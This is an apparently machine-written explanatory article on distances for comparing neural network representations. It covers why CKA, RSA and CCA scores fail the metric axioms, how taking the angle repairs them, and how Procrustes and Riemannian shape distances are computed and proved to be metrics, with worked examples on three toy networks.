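# Metrics for comparing neural network representations: Bures distances, shape distances and the scores that are not metrics

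## What is being compared, and what makes a distance a metric?

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron responds to the input with a number called its activation. A layer's activations for a set of inputs are its representation of those inputs. Researchers compare representations to find out whether two systems process the same inputs in the same way. The systems may be two networks that began training from different random weights, two networks with different designs, or a network and a set of neurons recorded in an animal's visual cortex.

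Such a comparison usually produces a single number, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty ways to compute it. A few are distances in the strict mathematical sense, including the shape distances, which come from the statistical study of geometric shape, and the Bures distance, which comes from quantum information theory. Most of the popular ones are not, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), the standard score in machine learning. This distinction matters little for ranking two or three pairs of networks, but it matters more for clustering hundreds of networks or placing them all in one space.

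### Probe inputs and the activation matrix

The researcher gives every network the same fixed list of M inputs, called the probe inputs. The responses of a layer with N neurons form an M × N activation matrix X, with one row per probe input and one column per neuron. X is a sample of the function that the layer computes, taken at M points.

Suppose the probe inputs are four pictures: a large red object, a small red one, a large blue one and a small blue one. The vector u = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 is a response that depends only on color, and v = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 is a response that depends only on size. Network A has one neuron, with response u. Network B has two neurons, with responses u and v. Network C has one neuron, with response v.

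| Probe input | Network A | Network C | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-large | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| red-small | 1/2 | −1/2 | (1/2, −1/2) |
| blue-large | −1/2 | 1/2 | (−1/2, 1/2) |
| blue-small | −1/2 | −1/2 | (−1/2, −1/2) |

The Frobenius norm of the difference, ‖X − Y‖, is an obvious but unreliable way to compare two such matrices. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X − Y. It can't be computed for A and B, because one matrix has one column and the other has two. Even when the widths match, the order in which a network's neurons are listed is arbitrary, so column 7 of one network has no particular relation to column 7 of another. For example, a copy of network B that lists the size neuron first computes exactly what B computes, yet its matrix is at a distance of 2 from B's. The matrix of a dead network, whose two neurons always output zero, is closer to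 B's than the copy's is, at a distance of √2, about 1.41.

As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, two networks share no coordinate system, so their representations cannot be correlated directly. Every measure discussed here relies instead on a shared list of probe inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this across fifteen languages and twenty-seven representations, using vowels because phoneticians can measure their acoustic arrangement without a neural network. The effect they wanted to measure, the advantage of pre-trained speech and audio models over simple spectral features, was 0.0545. Swapping which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed this gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories had no measurable effect. The rankings of models held up under these choices,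 but the rankings of languages changed.

### Nuisance transformations

Reordering neurons is an example of a nuisance transformation, a change to the activations that a comparison should ignore. A measure that gives the same value before and after such a change is invariant to it. Klabunde and colleagues list the kinds of transformation that researchers usually consider. Applied to network B, whose neurons are (u, v), they look like this:

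| Transformation | Network B becomes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation (reordering neurons) | (v, u) | all distances and angles between responses |
| Orthogonal (rotation, reflection or both) | ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2) | all distances and angles between responses |
| Isotropic scaling (one factor for everything) | (3u, 3v) | angles, and the ratios of distances |
| Translation (a constant added to each neuron) | (u + 5, v + 2) | distances |
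| Invertible linear (any mixing that can be undone) | (u, 10v) | in general, neither distances nor angles |

Permutations are a special case of orthogonal transformations, which are a special case of invertible linear ones. An orthogonal transformation multiplies X on the right by a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. The four rows of B's matrix are the corners of a unit square, which an orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects without changing its shape. The invertible linear transformation in the last row stretches the square into a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide, so size now counts for far more than color.

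There is a reasonable argument that a comparison should ignore every invertible linear transformation of the activations. The next layer multiplies the activations by its own weights, and those weights could undo the transformation, leaving the network's output unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues trace the argument to a 2017 paper by Maithra Raghu and colleagues.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why a measure should not ignore all invertible linear transformations. The first rests on a theorem. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, and its responses to those inputs are linearly independent, then some invertible linear transformation turns its activation matrix into that of any other such layer of the same width. A measure that ignores all these transformations must therefore give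 every such layer the same score, and some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples. The second reason is that the amount by which activations are stretched in each direction carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar directions of large variance. The paper concludes that a measure should ignore only orthogonal transformations and overall scale.

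That is a reasonable default, but it ignores changes in what individual neurons respond to. The orthogonal transformation in the table turns a color neuron and a size neuron into two neurons that each respond to a mixture of color and size, and an invariant measure cannot detect the change. This is a loss if individual neurons matter to how a system works, and the lecture notes *Model-Brain Mapping Methods* (Kazemian, 2025) argue on these grounds for measures that match neurons to neurons. Khosla and Williams introduced one in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). The choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that each measure is based on its own assumption about which transformations are irrelevant, and that different measures often give conflicting answers.

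### Centering, kernel matrices and the nuclear norm

Translations are the easiest nuisance to remove. Subtracting each neuron's average response over the probe inputs removes any constant added to that neuron. A neuron with responses (3, 3, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, −1, −1). In matrix form, the centered version of X is CX, where C = I − (1/M)11ᵀ is the centering matrix and 1 is a column of M ones. The responses u and v already average zero, so centering doesn't change them.

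Orthogonal transformations call for a different trick. Instead of recording how each neuron responds to each input, one can record how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are. The kernel matrix does this:

K_X = CXXᵀC

The matrix XXᵀ has M rows and M columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the centered responses to inputs i and j (the sum, over neurons, of the product of the two responses). An orthogonal transformation replaces X with XQ but leaves this matrix unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The matrix's size doesn't depend on the number of neurons either, so a layer of 50 neurons and a layer of 5,000 yield matrices of the same size.

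In network A's kernel matrix, the entry is 1/4 for every pair of inputs with the same color and −1/4 for every pair with different colors. Network C's matrix has the same two values, but they depend on size instead of color. Network B's matrix is the sum of these two, because a kernel matrix adds up one table from each neuron. It has 1/2 on the diagonal, 0 for pairs that differ in one feature, and −1/2 for pairs that differ in both. Since a wider layer adds up more tables, some researchers divide by the number of neurons, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) do in *Centered Kernel Distance*. This changes only the overall scale.

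The kernel matrix also fixes the distances between responses. Writing K for K_X, the squared distance between the responses to inputs i and j is

K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

which is the form in Williams (2025), *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*. (Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, print the last term as K_ij², which is a slip.) For network B, red-large and red-small lie at a squared distance of 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, a side of the square. Red-large and blue-small lie at 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, its diagonal. In network A, red-large and red-small lie at distance zero: a network with only a color neuron cannot tell them apart.

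Any matrix acts on space as an orthogonal transformation, then a stretch or squash along perpendicular axes, then another orthogonal transformation. The stretch factors are its singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖·‖_*. A matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 4 has a nuclear norm of 7 and a Frobenius norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Network A's activation matrix has one singular value, 1, so its nuclear norm is 1. Network B's has two, both equal to 1, so its nuclear norm is 2. Orthogonal transformations don't change singular values. The nuclear norm appears in the formula for the best orthogonal alignment of two networks.

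### The metric axioms

A metric is a distance d that obeys three rules, which Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, adapted to networks:

- **Equivalence:** d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent.
- **Symmetry:** d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- **Triangle inequality:** d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y) for any third representation Z.

The triangle inequality is the metric property that matters most in practice. If two networks each lie within 0.2 of a third, they cannot lie more than 0.4 from each other. When a clustering algorithm groups both with the third, the two are therefore reasonably close to each other as well. Without the triangle inequality, two networks could both be rated nearly identical to a third and still be rated very different from each other. Williams and colleagues note that many standard methods for clustering and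 nearest-neighbor search depend on this property for their guarantees.

Textbooks usually state a stricter version of the equivalence rule, in which the distance is zero only when the two objects are equal. A distance that ignores nuisance transformations is designed to break this stricter rule. For example, network B and its reordered copy have different activation matrices, but the distance between them should be zero. On raw matrices, such a distance is a pseudometric, which obeys the other rules but may be zero between different objects.

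The distance becomes a full metric if we redefine the objects being compared. We group all the matrices that nuisance transformations can turn into one another into a single object, called an equivalence class. B, its reordered copy and every rotated version of it then belong to the same class, and the distance between two classes is zero only if they are the same class. Similarly, the arrows (1, 1) and (2, 2) differ, but the angle between them is zero, so the angle is only a pseudometric on arrows, though it is a metric on directions.

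*Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (Duong et al., 2022) gives two conditions under which the smallest distance that nuisance transformations can achieve between two representations is a metric on the equivalence classes. First, the transformations must form a group: the set includes the transformation that changes nothing, an inverse for each transformation, and the composition of any two. Without inverses, X could be equivalent to Y without Y being equivalent to X. Second, the transformations must be isometries: applying the same one to two activation matrices must leave the distance between them unchanged. Orthogonal transformations meet both conditions. Invertible linear transformations form a group but are not all isometries, since they can stretch one direction and leave another unchanged.

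### Two families of measures

Harvey and colleagues sort the existing measures into two families. In the first, the researcher looks for a transformation that aligns one network's neurons with the other's, then measures how well they match. This family includes the Procrustes distance, which permits only orthogonal transformations, and two older scores.

**Regression R²** measures how well weighted sums of one network's neurons reproduce the other's. With X and Y centered, it is the fraction of the variance in X that the best linear fit from Y captures, R² = 1 − min_W ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖², where W is the matrix of weights.

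**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of the pairs' correlations is a common summary score.

The second family skips the alignment. For each network, the researcher builds an input-by-input table, in which the neurons no longer appear, and compares the tables.

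**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, builds a table for each network of the distances between its responses to each pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two networks' tables, typically Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the distances.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, uses kernel matrices. It treats each as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

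CKA = Tr[K_X K_Y] / √(Tr[K_X²] · Tr[K_Y²])

Here Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Tr[K_X K_Y] is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. This is the linear version, which is the most common. Others replace the inner product with a nonlinear measure of similarity.

Separate research communities developed RSA and CKA, but the two methods are closely related. Williams proved that RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives exactly the linear CKA score if one centers the distance tables and compares them by cosine similarity.

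The two families are also more closely related than they look. Harvey and colleagues point out that two networks have identical tables of Euclidean distances exactly when an orthogonal transformation and a translation turn one set of responses into the other. Aligning the neurons and comparing the tables therefore treat the same representations as equivalent, but they can give different distances between representations that are not equivalent.

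## Why do common similarity scores fail to be metrics?

The similarity scores CKA, RSA and CCA are highest when two representations match. A distance should be zero when they match, so researchers usually subtract the score from 1. Even so, Klabunde and colleagues list none of the three scores among the true metrics in their catalogue. The three small networks introduced above show why. B has both A's color neuron and C's size neuron, which puts it halfway between them.

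### The scores on three networks

Regression breaks the symmetry rule. B's neurons predict A's only neuron perfectly, because B contains a copy of it, so R² = 1. A's color neuron predicts B's color neuron but not its size neuron, and each of these carries half of B's variance, so R² = 1/2. The value of 1 − R² between A and B is therefore 0 or 0.5, depending on which network we predict. Averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric, but it still violates the triangle inequality. The average is 0.25 between A and B and 0.25 between B and C, but 1 between A and C, whose neurons don't predict each other.

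The asymmetry can be useful, because testing whether one network contains all the information in another requires a measure that depends on direction. But such a measure is not a distance, and neither is projection-weighted CCA, a variant that weights each correlation by its importance to one of the two networks.

CKA is symmetric, so only the triangle inequality is in doubt. B's kernel matrix is the sum of A's and C's, which gives Tr[K_A K_B] = 1, Tr[K_A²] = 1 and Tr[K_B²] = 2. The CKA of A and B is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.707. The CKA of B and C is the same, and that of A and C is 0. If we use 1 − CKA as the distance, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586, while the distance from A to C is 1. This violates the triangle inequality, which requires the sum to be at least 1.

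RSA needs the distances between responses. The four pictures form six pairs, two of each kind:

| Pairs of pictures that differ in | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| size only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| color only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | √2 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation replaces these distances with their ranks from 1 to 6, and tied distances share the average of their ranks. Down the columns, A's ranks are 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5, B's are 2.5, 2.5 and 5.5, and C's are 4.5, 1.5 and 4.5. The correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and −0.5 between A and C. One minus the correlation is therefore 1.5 between A and C, which is more than the sum of its values from A to B and from B to C, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

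Mean CCA fails worse, because it breaks the equivalence rule as well as the triangle inequality. Kornblith and colleagues define it as the sum of the canonical correlations divided by the number of neurons in the smaller network. A has one neuron, which correlates perfectly with B's color neuron, so the mean is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance from B to C is 0 for the same reason, but the distance from A to C is 1, which breaks the triangle inequality. The equivalence rule fails because A and B are at distance 0 even though B responds to size and A does not.

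### One minus a cosine is half a squared distance

CKA and RSA fail for the same reason: both are cosines. CKA is a cosine by definition. Pearson's correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers once each list has had its mean subtracted, and Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, spells out what follows. For two vectors x and y of length 1 at an angle θ,

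‖x − y‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ, so 1 − cos θ = ½‖x − y‖²

Subtracting a cosine from 1 gives half of a squared distance, and squared distances violate the triangle inequality even for points on a straight line. Schubert gives the example of the points 0, 1 and 2, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

Any function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upward will break the triangle inequality when the angles are small and the middle item lies on the arc between the other two (van Dongen and Enright, 2012, *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*). One such function is 1 − cos θ, which is close to θ²/2 for small angles, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the value. B's kernel matrix is the sum of A's and C's, so it lies on the arc between them.

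The same problem occurs in genetics and brain imaging, where one minus Pearson's correlation is a standard choice for clustering. Solo (2019) shows in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* that this score violates the triangle inequality by a wide margin, and warns that two members of a cluster can therefore be arbitrarily far apart.

One minus a cosine can violate the triangle inequality only by a limited factor. It is half of a squared distance, and (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², so the value between two networks is never more than twice the sum of their values to a third. If two networks each have a CKA of 0.99 with a third, their CKA with each other is at least 0.96. The factor grows with the number of steps in a longer chain. One minus mean CCA has no such limit, since two networks can each be at zero from a third without being at zero from each other.

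Subtracting a similarity score from 1 does sometimes give a metric. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score built from questions of the form "is input i closer to j than to k?" The score is the share of these questions that have the same answer in both networks, so one minus the score is the share with different answers, and this is a metric. If A and C give different answers to a question, B's answer must differ from at least one of theirs, so the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If ties count as a separate answer, A and B differ on two thirds of the questions, as do B and C, while A and C differ on all of them. The distances through B therefore add up to 4/3, which is more than the direct distance of 1.

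### Taking the angle instead

The simplest fix is to use the angle, θ = arccos(score). Vectors of length 1 are points on a sphere, and the angle between two of them is the length of the shortest arc that joins them. A path through a third point can't be shorter, so the angle satisfies the triangle inequality.

Williams and colleagues prove this in their *Supplementary Information*. Let x and y be the end points and z the point between them, with an angle a from x to z and an angle b from z to y. Each end point splits into a part along z and a part perpendicular to it:

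x = z cos a + u sin a and y = z cos b + v sin b

Here u and v are unit vectors perpendicular to z. The cosine of the angle between x and y is their inner product, cos a cos b + ⟨u, v⟩ sin a sin b. Since ⟨u, v⟩ is at least −1, this cosine is at least cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which equals cos(a + b). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle from x to y is at most a + b. It equals a + b when u and v point in opposite directions, with z on the arc from x to y.

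| Score | One minus the score: through B, and direct | Angle: through B, and direct |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.293 + 0.293 < 1 | 45° + 45° = 90° |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.5 + 0.5 < 1.5 | 60° + 60° = 120° |
| Mean CCA, divided by the smaller size | 0 + 0 < 1 | 0° + 0° < 90° |
| CCA, normalized for both sizes | 0.293 + 0.293 < 1 | 45° + 45° = 90° |

For CKA and RSA, the repaired distance places B exactly halfway between A and C. The square root √(2 − 2 cos θ) is also a metric. It is the length of the straight line through the sphere between the two points. For CKA, this gives a distance of 0.765 + 0.765 = 1.53 from A to C through B, compared with 1.41 directly.

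Using the angle does not make mean CCA a metric, because the score is already 1 for two networks that are not equivalent. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, so it depends only on the subspace that each network's neural responses span. A's responses span a line that lies in the plane spanned by B's. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) discusses this situation in general. A distance that is zero whenever one subspace contains the other is not a metric, and no function of it will be one, because it does not distinguish containment from equality.

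To repair CCA, Williams and colleagues change what the sum of canonical correlations is divided by. They first whiten each activation matrix, rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction. The whitened matrix of a network with n linearly independent neurons has a Frobenius norm of √n. The cosine between two whitened and aligned matrices is therefore the sum of the canonical correlations divided by √n_X · √n_Y, where n_X and n_Y are the two networks' sizes. The arccos of this cosine is a metric. If the sizes are equal, the cosine is the ordinary mean of the correlations. For A and B, the cosine is 1/√2, which gives the 45° in the last row of the table.

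Ye and Lim offer a different solution. They measure from the smaller subspace to the furthest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one. The furthest line in B's plane from A's color line is the size line, so A and B are 90° apart. Both this distance and the 45° one are metrics, so the axioms alone do not determine how far A is from B. A distance can also obey every axiom without being useful. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) give the example of a distance that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others, which cannot show that one pair of networks is closer than another. They therefore also require that the distance between two points be the length of some path between them, or the limit of such lengths. The angle derived from CKA meets this requirement because it is the length of an arc.

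### How often violations occur in real data

Violations of the triangle inequality should be most common in large collections of similar networks. Among similar networks, one minus the cosine behaves like a squared distance, which can violate the inequality. A large collection also gives each pair more third networks that could produce a violation. If all the networks are very different, every value is close to 1, so any two add up to nearly 2, which is more than the third.

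In 2021 Williams and colleagues looked for violations of the triangle inequality in two collections. The first was a set of recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, mostly in and around the visual system, made while the animals watched a movie. The second was a sample of 2,000 image-classification networks from NAS-Bench-101, a public database of network designs. They counted a pair as a violation if the distance between its two members was greater than the sum of their distances to some other member of the collection.

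| Collection | Score subtracted from 1 | Pairs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain regions | cosine of the Riemannian shape distance | 17 of 1,128 | 1.5% |
| Mouse brain regions | Spearman RSA | 14 of 1,128 | 1.2% |
| NAS-Bench-101, first layer | cosine of the Riemannian shape distance | 10,128 of 100,000 sampled | 10.1% |

Williams and colleagues subtract the score in the first and third rows from one to get what they call the "linear heuristic". They introduce this heuristic as one minus the mean canonical correlation (mean CCA), which earlier studies had used. But they computed the score with a setting, α, that controls how much the matrices are whitened. At α = 0 the matrices are fully whitened and the score is mean CCA. They used α = 1, which centers the matrices without whitening them. The score is then the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance, the smallest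 angle between two centered activation matrices over all orthogonal transformations. These two counts therefore show how often one minus the cosine of a metric violates the triangle inequality. They are not violation rates for mean CCA as researchers had been using it, or for CKA.

The higher violation rate in NAS-Bench-101 fits the expectation about large collections, since a pair of networks in the sample has up to 1,998 possible intermediates, while a pair of mouse regions has only 46. The counts don't measure the size of each violation, so a detour that is 1% shorter than the direct route counts as much as one that is 40% shorter.

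Williams and colleagues then tested whether using the linear heuristic instead of the angle affects a later analysis. They grouped the mouse regions with each by hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two closest groups. The two trees were 85.1% similar on a standard measure of agreement.

The 17 violations may not explain all of this difference. The trees came from Ward's method, which chooses each merger by how much it increases the spread within groups. That depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Taking the arccos stretches some distances more than others, which can change the tree even if no triangle inequality is broken. The comparison shows that the choice between a cosine and an angle affects a clustering, but not how much of the effect comes from violations or which tree is closer to the real organization of the brain.

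### Does the repair matter if the rankings stay the same?

Taking the arccos makes no difference for some uses, because transformations of this kind preserve all rankings of distances, as Van Dongen and Enright note. If A is more similar to B than to C according to CKA, it is also closer to B in angle. Williams and colleagues say that researchers often use these scores only to judge which of two pairs is more similar, and the arccos does not affect that judgment. It also does not change the list of a network's nearest neighbors if one computes every distance. Single-linkage and complete-linkage clustering merge groups according to their closest or most distant pair of members. Both depend only on the order of the distances, so they build a tree with the same branches with or without the arccos.

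The objection is correct for CKA and RSA, so published rankings based on them don't need to be redone just because these scores are not metrics. It does not apply to regression, which has no single ranking to preserve, or to CCA between networks of different sizes. For CCA, dividing by √n_X · √n_Y instead of the smaller size can change which pair is more similar. Only the original score rates B and A as no less similar than A and itself.

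Other analyses use the triangle inequality directly. The clearest case is fast nearest-neighbor search, as Schubert describes. Suppose we want every item within some radius of a query, and we already know the distances from a reference item to the query and to a candidate. By the triangle inequality, the candidate is at least as far from the query as the difference between these two distances. If that difference is larger than the radius, the search can skip the candidate without computing its distance from the query.

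With one minus CKA, this can discard the right answer. Let A be the query, C the reference item and B the candidate, and search for everything within 0.5 of A. The distance from A to C is 1 and from C to B is 0.293, so the rule puts B at least 0.707 from A and skips it. B's actual distance is 0.293. With angles, the rule gives 90° − 45° = 45°, which is exactly right. Schubert also derives a version of the rule that works on the cosines themselves and needs no arccos:

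cos(x, y) ≤ cos(x, z) · cos(z, y) + √((1 − cos²(x, z)) · (1 − cos²(z, y)))

In the example, it caps the CKA of A and B at 0.707, the true value. So the original scores are enough for a correct search, as long as the search doesn't treat one minus the score as a distance.

Skipping comparisons is worthwhile when each one takes a lot of computing. Williams and colleagues compared every possible pair of their 2,000 networks, about two million pairs for each layer, and put the total computing time for their NAS-Bench-101 experiments, including pilots and some unpublished ones, at 260 core-years. A similar concern arises in genetics. In *On triangle inequalities of correlation-based distances for gene expression profiles*, Chen, Ng and colleagues (2023) write that a popular correlation distance fails the triangle inequality and so lacks benefits such as faster searching and clustering.

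Clustering guarantees depend on it too. Dasgupta and Long's *Performance guarantees for hierarchical clustering* gives an algorithm that builds a tree in any metric space. For every number of clusters, the radius of the tree's largest cluster is at most eight times the lowest possible. The paper also shows that the popular methods have no fixed limit of this kind. For complete linkage, *Upper and lower bounds for complete linkage in general metric spaces* proves that the worst-case factor grows in proportion to the number of clusters. Neither guarantee applies to the trees of mouse brain regions, which came from Ward's method. A researcher who prefers to report one minus the cosine can still run Dasgupta and Long's algorithm on the angles. The largest radius, measured as one minus the cosine, is then at most 64 times the lowest possible, because multiplying an angle by eight multiplies one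 minus its cosine by at most 64.

Distances that violate the triangle inequality also can't be drawn accurately. No three points in a flat space of any dimension are 0.293, 0.293 and 1 apart, so any map of A, B and C based on one minus CKA must distort at least one of the distances. The angles of 45°, 45° and 90° fit on a straight line with B in the middle. Larger sets of angles don't always fit exactly in a flat space, but an embedding, which assigns each network a point in such a space, at least starts from distances that satisfy the triangle inequality.

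## How do shape distances work?

Shape distances compare activation matrices directly, whereas the arccos of CKA is a metric on kernel matrices. To compute a shape distance, we find the orthogonal transformation that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's, then measure the remaining gap.

### Kendall's definition of shape

In 1977 the statistician David Kendall defined the shape of an object as the geometrical information that remains after we remove its location, scale and rotation. Dryden and Mardia's textbook *Statistical Shape Analysis* follows this definition. The object is a set of labeled points, or landmarks. A biologist might mark the same ten anatomical points on every skull, so that point 3 on one skull corresponds to point 3 on another.

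The lecture notes *Shape Space and Distances* remove these properties one at a time. Subtracting the average position of the points removes location, and dividing the centered matrix by its Frobenius norm removes scale. The result, which Kendall named the pre-shape, is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in a high-dimensional space. Rotating the object moves this point around the sphere, and the set of all positions it can reach is one shape. The distance between two shapes is the shortest distance between their sets. Skipping the division keeps the object's size, and the result is then called the size-and-shape.

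In an activation matrix, the probe inputs are the landmarks and the neurons supply the coordinates, so the landmarks of a network with N neurons lie in N dimensions instead of three. The shape of network B is a square with corners labeled red-large, red-small, blue-small and blue-large.

Williams and colleagues adapt Kendall's definition to networks by allowing reflections as well as rotations, which together make up the orthogonal transformations. Under Kendall's definition, mirror images count as different shapes, which makes sense for objects such as left and right hands. But swapping two neurons is a reflection, and the order of neurons is arbitrary, so networks need a definition that ignores reflections.

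### The two distances and how to compute them

The Procrustes distance P and the Riemannian shape distance θ* are

P(X, Y) = min ‖CX − CYQ‖

θ*(X, Y) = min arccos( ⟨CX, CYQ⟩ / (‖CX‖ ‖CY‖) )

Both minimums are over all orthogonal matrices Q, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains P as the Euclidean distance between two vectors, and θ* as the angle between them, after removing rotations and reflections. Unlike θ*, P depends on the overall scale of the activations.

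There are infinitely many orthogonal matrices, but no search is necessary. Expanding the square gives

‖CX − CYQ‖² = ‖CX‖² + ‖CY‖² − 2 Tr[XᵀCYQ]

Only the last term depends on Q, so the Q that makes this trace largest gives both P and θ*. Peter Schönemann found it in 1966. Write XᵀCY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. The trace then equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQU. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = VUᵀ, and its value is the sum of the singular values. (The lemma in Williams and colleagues' supplement prints Q as UVᵀ, but their proof gives VUᵀ.)

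The whole calculation takes five steps:

1. Subtract each neuron's average response, which gives CX and CY.
2. Multiply them to form XᵀCY, which has one row for each neuron of X and one column for each neuron of Y.
3. Find the singular values of this matrix.
4. Add them up to get the nuclear norm, s.
5. Compute P = √(‖CX‖² + ‖CY‖² − 2s) or θ* = arccos(s / (‖CX‖ ‖CY‖)).

Computing the distance between two networks with N neurons each, using M probe inputs, takes O(MN² + N³) operations. The MN² term comes from forming XᵀCY, which has N² entries that are each a sum of M products. The N³ term comes from finding the singular values. With 10,000 probe inputs and 500 neurons, the MN² term is 20 times the N³ term.

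The five steps also work when X and Y have different numbers of neurons, and Harvey and colleagues prove that the triangle inequality still holds. For the three small networks they give:

| Pair | XᵀCY | s | P | θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 0) | 1 | √(1 + 2 − 2) = 1 | arccos(1/√2) = 45° |
| B and C | (0, 1)ᵀ | 1 | √(2 + 1 − 2) = 1 | arccos(1/√2) = 45° |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | √(1 + 1 − 0) = √2 | arccos(0) = 90° |

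The angles put B exactly halfway between A and C. They happen to equal the angles from CKA here, but this does not always hold. The route through B has length 2 by P, while the direct route has length 1.41, so B lies off the direct path. This is because B's matrix, with two neurons, has a norm of √2, while A's and C's have a norm of 1. If we halve all of B's activations, its distance to A and to C falls to 0.707, and it lies exactly halfway by P too.

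P also fixes a problem with the plain Frobenius distance, which put B closer to a dead network than to a copy of itself with reordered neurons. For the copy, both singular values are 1, so s = 2 and P = √(2 + 2 − 4) = 0. The dead network is still √2 away from B. θ* is undefined for the dead network because its landmarks all coincide and so have no shape.

Statisticians use the name "Procrustes distance" for several quantities, so it helps to check which one a paper means. *Shape Space and Distances* lists three that first rescale both matrices to norm 1. The partial Procrustes distance is 2 sin(θ/2), the full Procrustes distance is sin θ, and the angle θ itself is what the notes call simply the Procrustes distance. The three are almost equal for similar shapes, but for A and C they are 1.41, 1 and 1.57 (90° in radians).

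### Why the triangle inequality holds

The proof for P takes three steps. Let X, Y and Z be centered activation matrices, let Q₁ be the best alignment of Z to X, and let Q₂ be the best alignment of Y to Z. Applying Q₂ and then Q₁ to Y is one way to align Y to X, though perhaps not the best way. So

P(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YQ₂Q₁‖
≤ ‖X − ZQ₁‖ + ‖ZQ₁ − YQ₂Q₁‖
= ‖X − ZQ₁‖ + ‖Z − YQ₂‖
= P(X, Z) + P(Z, Y)

The second line is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices, with ZQ₁ as the intermediate point. The third line drops Q₁ from the last term, because applying the same orthogonal transformation to both matrices doesn't change the distance between them. The same argument proves the inequality for θ*, with the angle in place of the Frobenius distance.

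The proof relies on the permitted transformations being isometries and forming a group. The group condition ensures that Q₂Q₁ is a permitted transformation, which the first line requires. Suppose we allow only rotations of at most 30°. Then network B is at distance zero from B rotated by 30°, which is at distance zero from B rotated by 60°. But no permitted rotation takes B to the version at 60°, and the distance between them is 0.73. This is greater than the sum of the two zero distances, so the triangle inequality fails.

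The third line holds only if the transformations preserve distances. Invertible linear transformations form a group, but not all of them preserve distances. Take three networks with one neuron each: u, 10u, and w = (u + v)/√2, which responds to a mixture of color and size. If we can multiply a neuron by any nonzero number to make it fit, u matches 10u exactly, so the distance between them is 0. The best fit of w to u leaves a gap of 0.71, but the best fit of w to 10u leaves a gap of 7.1. This violates the triangle inequality, because the route from w to 10u through u has a length of only 0.71. Symmetry fails too, because fitting 10u to w leaves a gap of 0.71 rather than 7.1.

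Williams and colleagues show that the linear isometries of these matrices are exactly the orthogonal transformations, so an alignment step can't include any stretching. One can still restrict the alignment to a smaller group of orthogonal transformations, or process the activations before aligning them.

Both distances are also lengths of paths, a property that Lange and colleagues require of a useful distance. After the best alignment, P is the length of the straight line between the two matrices, and θ* is the length of the arc between them on the sphere. Every point on these paths is a possible representation. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) relies on this path property to compare networks that share a design and initial weights but learn from differently altered training data. It uses θ* as the length of the shortest path through shape space and also measures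 the angles between the paths that representations follow.

### Squared Procrustes distance is not a metric

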